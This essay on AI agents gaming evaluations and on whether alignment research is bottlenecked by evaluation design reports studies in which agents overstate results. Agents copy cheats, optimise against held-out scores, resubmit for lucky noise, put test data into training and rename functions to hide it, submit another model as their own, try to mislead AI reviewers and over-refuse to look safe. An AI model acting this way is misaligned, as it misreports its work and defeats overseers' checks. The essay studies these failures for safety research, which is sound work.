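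The model is too simple in one respect, because the parts influence one another. A visible scoring function makes a hole easier to find and may also make an agent more willing to look for it. A very difficult task can make an agent willing to use a hole that it would ignore on an easy one. Still, it helps to keep the remedies apart:

| What gaming needs | What reduces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
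| A hole in the task | Repairing the grader, removing answers, checking that the task is solvable | Designers miss some holes |
| An agent that finds it | Hiding tests and grading code, keeping agents from seeing each other's work | Better agents find more |
| An agent willing to use it | Clear rules, a way to report a faulty task, different training | The effect varies between models |

An evaluator who needs a correct score should repair the task first, because no agent can exploit a flaw that has been removed. Hiding information from agents is less reliable and sometimes has drawbacks. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful gaming to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored performance on those tasks and stopped the Claude models' main method of cheating, though agents could still use special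 cases and false comparisons. Vaid's results also support keeping runs separate, since an agent can copy a cheat from a shared record even after a reviewer has rejected it.

Instructions mainly affect whether an agent is willing to game the evaluation, which is why they worked well on some models in the Dreadnode study and barely at all on others. Similarly, giving the agent a way to report a faulty task helps only if the agent prefers reporting the fault to passing.

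Developers can do more through training, but they can also make things worse. The obvious method is to penalise the model whenever a monitor detects gaming. METR warns that this also rewards gaming that the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring function, then fixing them so that exploiting them no longer raises the score. Højmark and colleagues, citing MacDiarmid and others, add that punishing bad behaviour may only change what a model believes its grader rewards, leaving its underlying preferences unchanged.

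The original claim is right about the score, because an agent can only get a false pass if the evaluation has a hole, and closing holes is the evaluator's job. None of the behavior in these experiments requires malice to explain it. Where the instructions were contradictory or the agent had no way to stop, fixing the problem removed much of the gaming. But the claim is wrong to treat malice as the only other explanation. Agents broke clear rules on tasks they could have done honestly, sometimes after questioning the result themselves, and some models did so far more often than others given the same opportunity.

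The difference matters outside evaluations too, because ordinary requests have loopholes that nobody will fix. Someone who reports a bug in `split_bill` doesn't write hidden tests and relies on the programmer to want a working function. An evaluation with no loopholes left can't reveal whether an agent wants that too, so evaluators have to test for it separately, with loopholes they add on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. It also varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut, to find out whether a general instruction can prevent tricks that the instruction's author didn't foresee.

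## Whether research effort is moving toward evaluation design

Evaluation design takes up skilled people's time with tasks such as repairing graders, reading transcripts and planting test loopholes. Wen and colleagues argue that the key bottleneck in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is moving "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals".

### The argument and its premises

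A research project needs ideas, experiments to test them, and a measure of success. If agents can supply the ideas and run the experiments for $22 an hour, as they did on the weak-to-strong problem, hiring more people to do that work adds little. Progress then depends on having a measure that agents can optimize without gaming it.

The experiment supports the first premise, that agents can propose and test ideas cheaply, at least on this problem. But people still had some influence on the ideas, because they assigned research directions. Agents that Wen and colleagues ran without assigned directions improved more slowly, reached a lower final score and soon converged on a few approaches.

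The second premise, which the experiment assumes, is that the problem has a trustworthy score. Wen and colleagues chose the problem because its results are easy to grade, and say that this isn't true of most alignment research today. They could calculate the score only because they had the correct labels, and even then it turned out to be open to gaming. Nobody would have those labels when supervising AI systems more capable than people.

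The experiment also did not measure how researchers divide their time. Wen and colleagues say they put substantial effort into making the datasets hard to game, and that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. This fits their argument, but it is only their impression from a single project.

### Ten alignment failures with several benchmarks each

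The August follow-up by Chen and colleagues is a better test because it studied ten alignment failures that each already had several measures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and applied each one to a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, measuring how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it had closed:

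gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, found by multiplying n numbers together and taking the nth root. An invented example with three benchmarks shows why this is harder to game than an ordinary average:

| Method | Gap closed on A | On B | On C | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
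| Exploits A and B | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Improves all three | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the separate audits.

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the evaluator also tested college-level knowledge, school maths and instruction-following. It rejected a method only if the model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's, which required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be noise on its own, but if the methods had no real effect, all ten scores would fall only about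 once in a thousand times. Some of the methods share a target model, so the ten results aren't fully independent, but a real loss of ability seems likely.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is unfair to the people, because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The scoring was also harsh on first attempts, since failing to improve a single benchmark gives a score of zero. In a fairer test of whether agents need human ideas, 30 new runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

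### How much the choice of measure mattered

The strongest evidence for the bottleneck argument comes from runs in which agents optimised only one benchmark. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark, which the agents hadn't optimised, and worsened results on a third. Three larger teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods' average change on the benchmarks they hadn't optimised was close to zero. Similar agents produced either a general improvement or one limited to a single benchmark, depending on what they were told to improve.

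A model could also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. In a week-long run on a much larger model, where agents worked on ten safety problems together, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed the check on refusals scored 21.6. Refusals were a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Chen and colleagues added this check before the run because they expected refusal to be the easiest way to look safe. Without the check, the agents would have reported more than twice the progress with a less useful model.

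Even several good benchmarks may stop being informative near the top of the leaderboard. On deception, the audit score (from 1 to 10, where lower is safer) was 7.5 for the untrained model, 5.4 for a method near the middle of the leaderboard and 5.7 for the winner. Most of the improvement on prompt injection also came by the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the gains stopped or only slowed.

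Besides the lucky reruns described earlier, the 39 confirmed cheating attempts included ten in which agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data and eight in which they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each proposal. Neither trick produced a leading method, so the safeguards seem to have worked, though Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

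Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. Other researchers had already published the benchmarks used in this study, but the team still had to select them and inspect about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate. For a new failure with no benchmark, agents would have nothing to optimise until someone built one.

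### Runs that looked successful

A researcher can see a rising score and conclude that a run went well when some of the work was gaming. In 2026, one alignment team gave research tasks to groups of four to six Claude agents, which usually worked for about 16 hours. The agents could see one another's submissions and a leaderboard based on a held-out score.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as "red", "dog" and "triangle", so that it could fill in the missing ones. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The team then took copies of the agents' conversations from different points in the run and asked each agent what it was trying to do. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly against the held-out score. A third had decided the held-out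 score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. The researcher had missed this behaviour, though the team doesn't think it spoiled the run. The method relies on agents describing their aims honestly, so it may have missed other cases.

Another run also went wrong, but with a more useful result. The agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) that would survive further training. The score reached its maximum almost immediately. The agents then designed harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found backdoors that survived. The team considered this its most successful run, and a repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way.

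The team suggests that the agents did better work because they had no score left to maximize. Two runs of one task are little evidence for that, but they show agents designing useful measures without being asked. It probably helped that the goal was clear and that the agents only had to make an existing test harder.

The agents did much worse when an AI judge scored a blog post on a vague subject. They noticed that the judge's scores varied and kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had hardly changed after about 150 submissions. When the team asked them to do better research, they mostly kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

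### Agents that train models

Post-training turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics chip to post-train a small model for a particular benchmark. It paired four models with seven benchmarks in subjects such as maths, coding and health advice.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by their developers. But the untrained models scored 18.1% when shown a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, which Rank and colleagues expect to be the easy part. These March 2026 scores are out of date for current agents. *TrainExplorer* (2026), for example, uses the benchmark to compare much newer ones.

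The rules prohibited training on test data and submitting a different model, and an AI judge checked each run. A run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score. In an extended set of runs, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these cases in 84 runs. In one case, it put test problems into its training data and changed the function names in an apparent attempt to hide this. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work.

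The highest-scoring agent also had the most flags, which leads Rank and colleagues to suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results are mixed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

One of the violations resulted partly from how the evaluation was set up. It used a benchmark of function calling, in which a model must write correct requests to other software, and the benchmark's test data was publicly available in a file section labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on this data, apparently without recognising it as test data. In the same study, an agent got a small Google model to 89% on this benchmark, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google's version has to do many other things well, so this is another case where agents could raise a narrow score much more easily than the general ability it is meant to measure.

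### Questions without a reliable score

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the main objection to relying on this kind of research. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

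Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in charge of something dangerous to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Deciding how much a substitute reveals about the real system is also a fuzzy task. An agent trained on human approval tends to make mistakes that its reviewers don't notice.

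The errors may also be shared. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose ten studies test whether a model is safe. A safe model passes every study, and an unsafe model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten about once in a thousand times. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, an unsafe model always passes. Its chance of passing all ten is then about 10%:

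0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, ten passes leave a 9% chance that it is unsafe, instead of 0.1%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, so running more of them may add much less evidence than it seems to.

Evaluation design could still be the bottleneck if this objection is right. The objection suggests that the work is harder than it seemed, because choosing a measure is one of the fuzzy tasks. But it undermines the hope that agents could do the rest of the work once they had good evaluations, since somebody still has to decide what the results mean.

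Wen and colleagues reply that if agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, people could use it on problems that nobody can grade directly. Researchers would first develop the method on well-defined problems with known answers. People would then act as the weak teacher on vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment really tests honesty, and the method would train a stronger model to judge those questions better than its teachers can.

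Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether the method still works on the vague question without already being able to judge the answers. They suggest practising on questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on research finished after the model's training data ends. Success there would be encouraging, but wouldn't prove that the method works where even experts are wrong. The method that Wen and colleagues tried at production scale made no clear difference, so the reply is still a research plan.

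### Where the effort is going

There is little direct evidence that research effort is moving toward evaluation design. Good evidence suggests that evaluators need more tasks, but most of it comes from METR, which already specializes in evaluation, and it doesn't include figures for staff or funding across the field.

METR's original time-horizon tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and in February 2026 METR said it had to build new ones. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests of its own.

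By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. This shows a growing need for evaluations, but it doesn't show that other researchers are changing what they do.

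The work that followed PostTrainBench suggests that effort is not moving toward evaluation design. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several projects that improved agents' scores on the benchmark, mostly by giving the agents better tools or procedures. RSI-Dojo itself generates new tasks, but for training agents. Once researchers had a usable score, many of them went back to inventing methods. The list covers only one small area, though, and was chosen to introduce RSI-Dojo.

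There is better evidence that carrying out research is taking less time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6. The study was a pilot on a single task with a clear score.

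A rough cost comparison also supports the bottleneck argument. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, the 404 hours of task review for the SWE-Bench Pro revision would cost about $60,000, more than three times the cost of the agents' weak-to-strong research.

But cheap labour can expose other bottlenecks too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

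research speed = √(labour × computing power)

If AI makes researchers nine times as productive but their computing power stays the same, research goes only three times as fast. Wen and colleagues largely avoided this limit by using small models. On problems that appear only in the largest models, researchers may run out of computing power before they run out of good evaluations.

Cotra was writing about METR's finding that Anthropic's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. That suggests AI is saving a great deal of research labour, but it gives little evidence of where the researchers now spend their time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that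 METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

### Whether agents can design the evaluations

If agents could design good evaluations, the bottleneck might move again. They can already do parts of this work, such as attacking and repairing graders, and in the backdoor run they replaced a test that had become too easy. Choosing what to measure seems harder for them. METR saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

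METR also asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers grade the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of them useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing where METR set the bar, but they suggest that models are improving and still do not produce designs an evaluator would use.

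Better designs would still need checking. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a measure designed by agents would spread to all later research that optimises it. Adding agent reviewers helps only if they catch different flaws. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three steps.

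People can check an evaluation without having designed it. They could run it on models with known or deliberately created faults, and have a different model try to game it. They would also have to read some transcripts, because an evaluation that catches every known fault may still miss one that nobody has thought of.
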